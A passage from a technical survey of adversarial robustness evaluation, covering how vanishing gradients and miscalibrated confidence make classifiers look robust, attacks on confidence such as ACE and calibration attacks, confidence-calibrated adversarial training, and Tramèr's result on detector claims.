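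The best-known case of a defence that relied on vanishing gradients predates most of this analysis. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure, called defensive distillation:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image at the same temperature.
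3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again dividing by $T$.
4. Use the second network with $T = 1$.

On one network, defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to the gradients used by the attack, which had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. The smaller gradients explain why the attack failed, but they do not show that adversarial examples had become rarer or farther from the original images.

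The gradients shrank because the last step stops dividing the logits by the temperature. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times as large, and they stay that large in use. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 482 for a distilled MNIST network, against 5.8 for an ordinary one. A margin of 5 between the divided logits in training becomes 500 in use, where $1-p_y$ is about $10^{-217}$ and rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. In the original results, the attack's success rate on MNIST images also fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

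In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation with small changes to JSMA, an attack that alters a few chosen pixels. Their main change was to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Targeted success on distilled MNIST networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels altered. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was therefore no harder to attack, although the comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distillation.

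Using logits directly did not always solve the problem. One version of JSMA already used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it still failed because it gives equal weight to all changes in logits. Raising the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 counts as much as changing a leading class's logit by 10. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes along with the rest.

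Carlini and Wagner later succeeded on every image under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, using attacks that compare the target's logit only with the largest other logit. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, but their measurements support this more clearly for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. With distillation, the average L2 change for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase, about 80%, could lower the success rate when the allowed change is small and fixed, so distillation may have given that network some real protection, though far less than originally claimed.

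Dividing the logits by $T$ made other attacks succeed against defensive distillation, but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

### Rescaling one network's logits

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale using a CIFAR-10 network with unusually large logits. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and after each division ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Dividing the logits doesn't change the predicted label, so any difference in measured accuracy came from the attack. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

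Their results for the undivided network on the full test set show how large the error can be.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.30% | |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 78.94% | 2.9% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 47.99% | 41.0% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% | 50.5% |

PGD on the logit margin also reduced accuracy to about 40%, with the same number of steps and restarts as the cross-entropy version. The network's developers reported 43.17% themselves, so they were not misled. But anyone who tested it only with standard PGD would have ranked it above every defence in the 2024 leaderboard described earlier.

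Croce and Hein ran the failed attack, PGD on the cross-entropy, with three step sizes, each with and without momentum (a rule that carries over part of the previous step), and all six versions gave exactly 78.94%. A working attack's results usually vary at least slightly with its settings, so the identical figures suggest that the steps left most of the images unchanged.

### When confidence is too low

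Small logits can also misdirect an attack. Rounding is not the obvious cause here, because multiplying logits by a small positive number does not bring $1-p_y$ near zero. It does change how the gradient weights the wrong classes. When confidence is spread almost evenly, they all have nearly the same weight, so the attack pushes the image toward all of them at once. When the logits are large, the runner-up has nearly all of this weight.

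Suppose there are ten classes, and brightening a pixel moves the runner-up 2 units closer to the true class and each of the other eight 1 unit further away. If the attack weights the nine wrong classes equally, the total is 2 − 8 = −6, so it darkens the pixel and moves the image away from the nearest error. If nearly all the weight is on the runner-up, the total is positive and the attack brightens the pixel.

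This may explain what happened with geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT). It gives more weight to training images near a decision boundary, measuring closeness by the number of PGD steps needed to change the predicted label. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 while generating PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with published figures for PGD on unscaled logits. Friendly adversarial training, in the second row, trains on attacked images that the network only just misclassifies.

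| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying by 10 moves GAIRAT from first place to last. It weakens the attack on the other two networks, probably because it pushes many margins into the range where gradients vanish. A margin of 2, for example, becomes 20. No single multiplier suits every network, and an evaluator who multiplied by 10 for all three would make friendly adversarial training look like an excellent defence.

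Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling restores a stronger gradient. That alone can't explain why scaling helps, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs. The change in the weights is a more likely explanation. Even 200 steps of PGD with a very small step size barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of running an attack for longer would not have exposed the weakness.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. As the factor rose, accuracy tended to fall for GAIRAT and for MAIL, another method that reweights training images. For the paper's own defence, AutoAttack found more errors than logit scaling. Trying several scales improves PGD but does not make it a worst-case attack.

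Label smoothing also limits confidence. It trains a network towards a lower target for the correct class, such as 90% instead of 100%, and shares the rest among the other classes. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reported that label smoothing and a related method could beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in both robustness and clean accuracy. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that label smoothing defeats most gradient attacks without making the network reliably robust. Attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points broke the defence.

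*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced this effect by combining training on FGSM images, larger random starting perturbations and label smoothing. The resulting network appeared robust because attacks failed near the original images. The paper also cites evidence that moderate smoothing can improve adversarial training, while too much reduces robustness. Label smoothing is therefore a reason to test with large steps and restarts, though it does not by itself indicate a fake defence.

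### A demonstration with text

The clearest evidence that temperature alone can make a classifier look robust comes from text classifiers. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) took a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, changed only its temperature, and then ran attacks that replace words or alter characters. Accuracy on the attacked reviews was as follows:

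| Attack | Original model | Overconfident copy | Overconfident copy, attacked after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (words) | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| BAE (words) | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Changing the temperature does not change the label the model assigns to any text, so clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. However, PWWS's success rate on reviews the model initially classified correctly fell from 77% to 33%.

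For the last column, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on ordinary labelled reviews, used the rescaled model to find adversarial texts, and then submitted those texts to the unchanged overconfident model. Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared. Because both columns test the same classifier, this is strong evidence that overconfidence had hindered the search for adversarial texts.

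Training can make a model overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted a form of adversarial training from computer vision, and the resulting model had an accuracy of 61.07% under the PWWS attack. They traced its extreme confidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under PWWS from 20.42% to 53.03%. When they calibrated the two models before attacking them, the accuracies fell to 23.08% and 21.36% respectively.

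They also made an underconfident copy, whose average top confidence was 50.00007%. Its apparent gains were smaller, with accuracy rising from 20.42% to 25.17% under PWWS and from 20.11% to 32.18% under DeepWordBug. Rounding is a plausible cause, because 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and only about 12 of them lie between 50% and 50.00007%. As a result, many changes to the input that should affect the confidence leave it the same or move it by one coarse step.

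Ordinary calibration did not solve the problem for the underconfident copy, whose accuracy under PWWS was still 27.58%. Choosing the temperature that minimised accuracy under attack on a validation set lowered this to 20.86%. Raina and colleagues suggest that their calibration program worked poorly because the correct temperature lay in the narrow range between 0 and 1. Fitting $1/T$ instead of $T$ might have helped, since the cross-entropy is convex in $1/T$.

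### Attacks that use only scores

Extreme confidence can also defeat attacks that don't use gradients, as it does with word-replacement attacks on text. One of these, PWWS, tries changes and measures how the model's probabilities respond. Score-based image attacks such as Square Attack and Sparse-RS search in a similar way. If they compute their loss from rounded probabilities, most changes appear to have no effect.

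If a service reports probabilities to four decimal places, any margin above about 9.9 in a two-class problem appears as 1.0000. An attacker who lowers the margin from 20 to 12 has removed 40% of it, but the reported probability stays at 1.0000, so the attacker may discard the change to the image.

When the top confidence is stuck at 1, whether the attacker can still measure progress depends on the precision of the scores. With unrounded 32-bit probabilities, the runner-up's probability remains usable up to a logit margin of about 88, so the attacker can calculate the margin from the ratio of the two probabilities. This doesn't work if the service has rounded the runner-up's probability to zero.

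### Finding the errors that the attack missed

An evaluator can first record the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero on clean images, along with the log-sum-exp margins. Many margins above 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 in bfloat16, are a warning even if most entries are nonzero, because the true-class term may be missing from the gradient. Normal values don't prove that the attack is working, though, since GAIRAT's weakness appeared only when Hitaj and colleagues changed the scale of the logits.

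The cheapest repair is to rescale the logits before the attack computes its loss. The evaluator should

1. make a copy of the network whose logits are divided by a temperature fitted on clean images,
2. generate the attacked images on that copy,
3. repeat with several larger and smaller temperatures, and
4. test all the resulting images on the original network, counting an image as robust only if it survives every version.

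Higher numerical precision cannot replace rescaling. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raises the first threshold from 16.6 to 36.7, which would not help with a distilled network whose margins are in the hundreds. Rescaling cannot repair gradients that are useless for other reasons. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All defence described earlier makes the network's output jump as the image changes, and the jumps remain at every temperature.

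A second repair replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that uses logits directly. The margin loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so high confidence does not make it vanish. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100 and leaves its signs alone. Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble, and they propose the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove the dependence on scale:

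$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67, and it stays −0.67 if the logits are 400, 200 and 100. With the larger logits, the cross-entropy is zero to the precision of any standard floating-point format. DLR is positive only when the classifier's label is wrong.

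Changing only the loss can make a large difference to an attack's success. APGD, the version of PGD that chooses its own step size, reduced one defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on 1,000 images to 59.0% with cross-entropy and 45.9% with DLR. But no loss was best on every network. On the network with the unusually large logits, the plain margin loss reduced accuracy to about 40%, and untargeted DLR only to about 44%. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy did best, reducing accuracy to 44.6%, compared with about 46% for the other two losses.

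Cross-entropy also has an advantage against classifiers with random components, whose output for the same image can vary. An image just past the decision boundary may be misclassified on one run and correctly classified on the next. Cross-entropy keeps lowering true-class confidence, so the errors it produces tend to persist. It was the best single attack in most of Croce and Hein's tests of such defences. DLR also cannot be used on two-class problems, because it needs a third class.

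If both cross-entropy and logit losses fail, the evaluator needs attacks that do not use the network's gradients. Square Attack was the most effective part of AutoAttack against k-Winners-Take-All, reducing accuracy to 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Query-based attacks with a small query limit can therefore overstate robustness too, and those that use rounded probabilities have the problem described above.

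Transfer attacks don't use the target's gradients or scores. Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one. But transfer is less dependable as a measurement. When Raina and colleagues attacked an overconfident model with adversarial texts found on their ordinary model, accuracy fell less than when they rescaled the overconfident model and attacked it directly.

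Decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label, are the most direct check on whether confidence is the obstacle. Changing the temperature leaves every label unchanged, so a decision-based attack with fixed random choices submits the same images and receives the same labels at every temperature. AutoAttack does not include one, since even its Square Attack uses scores. Because the label doesn't show progress until it changes, decision-based attacks can need many queries and may miss adversarial examples that a working gradient attack would find. If one finds errors within the budget on images that survived PGD, those errors count toward the misclassification rate, and the PGD result overestimated the classifier's robustness.

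## Attacks on confidence itself and classifiers that reject uncertain images

In many systems, the classifier's confidence determines what happens to an image. A hospital might accept a classifier's confident readings of X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist. An attacker can then do harm without changing any label, by changing which readings the radiologist checks. To get a wrong label accepted without review, an attacker must also make the classifier confident in it.

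### ACE, an attack with a success rate of zero

Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly and has its lowest confidence in the two it gets wrong. A user who accepts only the eight most confident predictions sees no errors. An attacker then alters the images so that the two wrong predictions have the highest confidence, without changing any predicted label. The eight most confident predictions now include both errors, so the user sees an error rate of 25%. The misclassification rate is still 20%, and the attack success rate and fooling rate are both zero.

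Average top confidence may barely change either, because the rises on wrong predictions offset the falls on correct ones. The average confidence drop would probably increase under the attack, since true-class confidence tends to fall in both groups, but it would not show that the order had been reversed.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, call this the Attack on Confidence Estimation, or ACE. It handles each image as follows:

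1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's confidence with respect to the image, and keep only the signs.
2. If the prediction is right, move every colour value by ε in the direction that lowers this confidence. If it is wrong, move every value the other way.
3. If the label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, leave the image alone.

An attacker without access to the network can compute the gradient on surrogate models and query the target only for its predicted label. With or without access, the attacker needs to know the true label. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this weakness and suggest that another accurate model could supply the label. Some attackers may not need it, such as one who wants a lender's model to be confident in every approval and doubtful about every refusal. Galil and El-Yaniv credit earlier work with a similar attack on one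 specialised type of model, while their attack, ACE, applies to most common ways of estimating confidence.

The damage appears in measures of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its top confidence $c(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) > \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i \text{ and } c(x_i) > \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) > \tau]}$$

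When confidence is informative, selective risk falls as the system classifies fewer images. One CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 5% on all images but only 0.5% on the 80% it was most confident about. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

The worst possible AURC depends only on the overall error rate $e$. The worst case occurs when every error ranks above every correct prediction in confidence. Selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/\text{coverage}$ beyond it, so the area is $e + e\ln(1/e)$. A random order gives an area of about $e$. The table compares these values with white-box results on ImageNet.

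| Network | AURC, no attack | ACE, ε = 0.0005 | ACE, ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |

At the larger budget, ACE came within 1% of the worst possible value for EfficientNet-B0. The network's accuracy was still 77.67%, but almost all of its most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. Even at the smaller budget, ranking predictions by confidence was a worse guide to their correctness than ranking them at random.

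A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, far below the 4 steps common for ImageNet. Attacks on confidence need less because they don't have to push an image across a decision boundary. But a budget of 0.0005 is only an eighth of a step, and saving the image in an ordinary file would erase most or all of the change. The result at 0.0005 therefore applies only to attackers who can feed fractional values directly into the network.

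Two defences helped at the small budget (ε = 0.0005) but not at the large one (ε = 0.005). Averaging ten ResNet-50 networks gave an AURC of 0.134 at the small budget, half the figure for a single network, but 0.511 at the large one. An adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 had an AURC of 0.145 at the small budget and 0.570 at the large one, where it did slightly worse than the ordinary version. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, which is fair only for the large budget.

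SelectiveNet, which is trained to abstain on some images, was no safer. It has a separate output, the selector, for accepting or rejecting each image. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Under ACE at 0.005, the error rate at the same coverage was 8.29%. These accepted errors amounted to 6.45% of all images, and the network misclassified 6.46% of all images in total, so the selector accepted almost every misclassified image. This attack targeted the softmax confidence and did slightly more harm than attacking the selector directly, which raised the error rate to 7.72%.

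### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, study four attacks that also try to keep every label:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the top class's probability and the runner-up's.
- The overconfidence attack raises top confidence towards 100%.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, as ACE does.
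- The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each image and moves the image towards it.

Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs the true labels. Obadinma and colleagues mainly built their attacks on Square Attack, which uses the model's output scores but not its gradients. They measured the damage by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The results below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (88% accuracy) and German traffic signs (about 97%).

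| Attack | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: average confidence | Traffic signs: ECE | Traffic signs: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.019 | 98.0% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.396 | 59.1% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.029 | 99.8% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.399 | 59.9% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.419 | 59.7% |

ECE barely reflects the harm done by the overconfidence attack. When every prediction has a confidence near 100%, ECE is close to the error rate, which is small for an accurate classifier. On CIFAR-100, the attack even improved a vision transformer's ECE from 0.064 to 0.043, because the network had been underconfident. A user who sees 99% confidence on every traffic sign can no longer tell which predictions to doubt. Obadinma and colleagues make the same point. AURC would be a better measure of this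 harm.

In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack could do much more damage. With 100 classes, confidence in a correct prediction could fall as low as 1%, which would raise ECE to about 0.99. The attack reached 0.606, probably because it stops lowering confidence once the top two classes are nearly tied, when the top class often still has close to half of the probability.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that began near 90% confidence on the ResNet, lowering it by 10 points took an average of 8.5 queries, and raising it by 10 took 36.5. Much of this difference may come from measuring confidence in percentage points. Moving from 90% to 80% changes the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.8, while moving from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.4. For images that began near 80%, gaining 10 points changes the log-odds 1.5 times as much as losing 10, and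 it took 1.5 times as many queries (9.8 against 6.5).

These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks that change labels. The detector SpectralDefense identified ordinary Square Attack images on CIFAR-100 with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy was 65.5% for the maximum miscalibration version, and for the overconfidence version it was 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

### Defences against calibration attacks

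Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two of their own against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
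| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection under attack, because it applies the same temperature to right and wrong predictions. Three leading RobustBench networks changed less under attack, with ECEs rising from between 0.137 and 0.190 to between 0.209 and 0.248. But they were already poorly calibrated before the attack, and they were only 62% to 69% accurate.

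AAA (Adversarial Attack Against Attackers) alters a network's output scores to defend against attacks that rely on querying them. Square Attack is one of these attacks, so the table shows AAA under favourable conditions. An attacker with the network's gradients could ignore the altered scores and might do more damage.

Compression scaling, one of the two new defences, is based on the assumption that an accurate classifier should rarely have low confidence, so it maps all confidence values into a high range, such as 80% to 100%. This limits ECE by construction. If a network with 88% accuracy always has at least 80% confidence, the gap between confidence and correctness is at most 0.2 on correct predictions and 1 on wrong ones, so ECE cannot exceed about 0.30 as long as the predicted labels stay the same.

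Compression does not change how images rank by confidence, though, so a user who accepts the most confident predictions would get the same errors as without the defence. Compression scaling also raises confidence on ambiguous clean images, which are the ones a person should check.

### Guarantees about calibration

A defence that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against another, so some researchers try to prove limits on how much damage an attack can do. Obadinma and colleagues describe two earlier examples. Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved bounds on the confidence of a "smoothed" classifier, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of an image. Emde and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to certified calibration, a worst-case bound on calibration error when an attacker can alter the images.

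Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound for existing medical image classifiers that requires no retraining. It covers L2 changes of size up to $R$ and treats each confidence bin separately. For bin $k$, let $A_k(\delta)$ and $P_k(\delta)$ be the accuracy and average confidence after a change $\delta$. The bound is

$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \le \underbrace{|\hat A_k - \hat P_k|}_{\text{gap on clean images}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2m_k}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{L_k R}_{\text{change in confidence}}$$

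Here $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin and $\alpha$, set to 0.05, is the accepted probability of error. $L_k$ is the steepest slope of confidence found for any image in the bin. The bound applies only to images far enough from the bin's edges that, by this estimate, no allowed change could move them out of the bin.

With 100 images, the sampling term is 0.136. If the clean gap is 0.05, the slope is 0.2 and $R$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.02, or about 0.21.

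Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image tasks with three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18, using four label-changing attacks and random noise. The bound held for 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled those used to compute it, but it was loose. For the two smaller transformers, it differed from the measured miscalibration by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale where a bound of 1 is true of any classifier. The bound held less often on three tasks whose test images differed from those used to compute it, and for ResNet-18 it held for only 23% to 57% of bins.

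The word "certified" is too strong for this result because the slope $L_k$ comes from the gradient at the clean image, and confidence may change more steeply a short distance away. Fillioux and colleagues call this a first-order approximation. They also replaced the separate sampling terms with one shared value because some bins held too few images, so the bound may be too low for those bins.

A more serious gap is that the sampling term accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not for an attacker who turns correct predictions into errors. Suppose the 100 images in the example each have 45% confidence in the predicted class and 44% in the runner-up, which is the true class whenever the prediction is wrong. Clean accuracy is 50%. The attacker leaves the wrong predictions alone and, on the correct ones, moves one percentage point of probability from the top class to the runner-up.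 Confidence stays at 45% and accuracy falls to zero, so the miscalibration is 0.45, more than twice the bound.

Fillioux and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee accuracy under attack. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so the bound is safe only where something else ensures that the labels cannot change. The experiments also did not include ACE or a maximum miscalibration attack, the most direct tests of a worst-case claim about calibration.

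### Robust error with a rejection threshold

A system that sends low-confidence images to a person changes what counts as a successful attack. The altered image must get a wrong label, and confidence in that label must reach the threshold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define the confidence-thresholded robust error for this setting:

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau\big]}$$

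The numerator counts the images for which some allowed change, including no change, gives a wrong label that passes the threshold. The denominator counts those for which some allowed change gives any label that passes. At $\tau = 0$ the classifier rejects nothing, so the formula gives the ordinary robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. As before, evaluators can only estimate the maxima by running attacks.

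Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold $\tau$ using only clean images. They take 1,000 held-out images, keep those the classifier labels correctly, and set $\tau$ so that at least 99% of them pass. They then attack 1,000 different images. If an evaluator chose the threshold to separate clean images from one set of attacked ones, the result would be weak evidence about other attacks. The 99% requirement also prevents a defence from looking robust by rejecting nearly everything.

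Suppose this procedure gives a threshold of 0.80, and before the attack the classifier labels five test images correctly and all five pass the threshold. One attacker stops as soon as the label is wrong, while another with the same perturbation budget maximises confidence in a wrong class.

| Image | Clean confidence | Wrong-class confidence, first attacker | Wrong-class confidence, second attacker |
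|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Both attackers succeed on every image if the system ignores confidence. With the threshold, the first attacker succeeds only on image 5, so the thresholded robust error is 1/5, or 20%. For the second attacker it is 4/5, or 80%. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would overestimate the benefit of rejection, which would appear to stop four-fifths of the errors mostly because that attack has the wrong goal.

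The same thing happened with a real network. On MNIST, at an L∞ budget of 0.3, Stutz and colleagues attacked a network trained to have low confidence in altered images:

| Attack | Robust error, no threshold | Robust error, with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, raising the cross-entropy | 100% | 0.2% |
| PGD, maximising confidence in a wrong class | 45.9% | 7.1% |

The usual attack, which increases cross-entropy loss, changed more than twice as many labels as the attack that maximised confidence, but almost none of its errors passed the confidence threshold of 0.85. Many more errors from the confidence-maximising attack passed. Cross-entropy depends only on confidence in the true class, so concentrating the remaining probability on a single wrong class does not increase the loss.

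An underconfidence attack could push every correct prediction below the threshold without raising thresholded robust error, because no wrong label would pass. A person would then have to review every image. Evaluators of a system with human review should therefore also report the share of correct predictions that an attack causes the system to reject.

### Training a network to doubt altered images

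The network in the MNIST example used confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label to attacked images with high confidence. CCAT instead uses a target that becomes more uncertain as the change $\delta$ grows:

$$\tilde y = \lambda \cdot (\text{all probability on the true class}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot \tfrac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

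Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.001, so the target assigns nearly equal probability to all $K$ classes. They hoped the network would also have low confidence for larger changes and other norms, which training did not include.

The table gives thresholded robust error under the worst attack for each image. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarial training used only L∞ attacks of up to 0.03.

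| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞, 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L2, 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

Rejecting uncertain images gave the ordinary networks practically no protection, because an attacker could make them highly confident in a wrong label for almost every image. CCAT's advantage was largest against L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, against the attack used to train both, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training. It did much worse than TRADES, a larger adversarially trained network with an error of 43.5%.

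The threshold did little harm on clean images. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, it reduced the error rate among accepted images from 10.1% to 6.7%. These figures and the 99% rule imply that about 4.6% of clean images would go to a person, and that the network would have labelled roughly four-fifths of those wrongly.

### Why a rejection rule needs attacks designed against it

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a confidence threshold, it has to maximise confidence in a wrong label, and it may need more computation than usual. On SVHN, a confidence-maximising PGD attack with 200 steps gave CCAT a thresholded robust error of 5.0%. With 1,000 steps the error was 22.8%, and doubling the steps to 2,000 added only half a point. Starting from a random point instead of the original image reduced the error to 5.2%, even with 2,000 steps. Stutz and colleagues reached their final figure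 of 39.1%, about eight times the 200-step result, by combining seven types of attack and 84 restarts.

Other ways of detecting attacked images have often failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that many of the ten proposed detectors it examined failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The confidence of adversarially trained networks still separated right predictions from wrong ones under PGD. But when Grabinski and colleagues used Square Attack, which was not used in training, the networks' confidence was about as poor a guide to whether a prediction was right as that of ordinary networks.

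Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to distrust strong claims about detection. He proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier, without a reject option, that is robust to changes of size ε/2. A detector is robust in this sense if it accepts the clean image with the right label and rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε.

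The classifier receives an image $\hat x$ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier returns the detector's label for it. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for any image that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image. Such an image always exists, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The image found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

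For a neural network the search would take far too long to be practical, but the theorem lets researchers compare claims about detectors with known results for classifiers. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of 1.45, where the best one known had 30%. According to Tramèr, the main reason for such claims is that most of the evaluations used fixed attacks not designed to evade the detector.

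The theorem does not prove these claims false, because a very slow classifier could conceivably be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction adds no data.

CCAT's result for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 passes this test. After allowing for rejected clean images, its error of 52.2% at size 2 implies a classifier with roughly 45% robust accuracy at size 1. Tramèr lists the best classifiers' robust accuracy as 66% at size 0.85 and 36% at size 1.35, so roughly 45% at size 1 is within the range already achieved.

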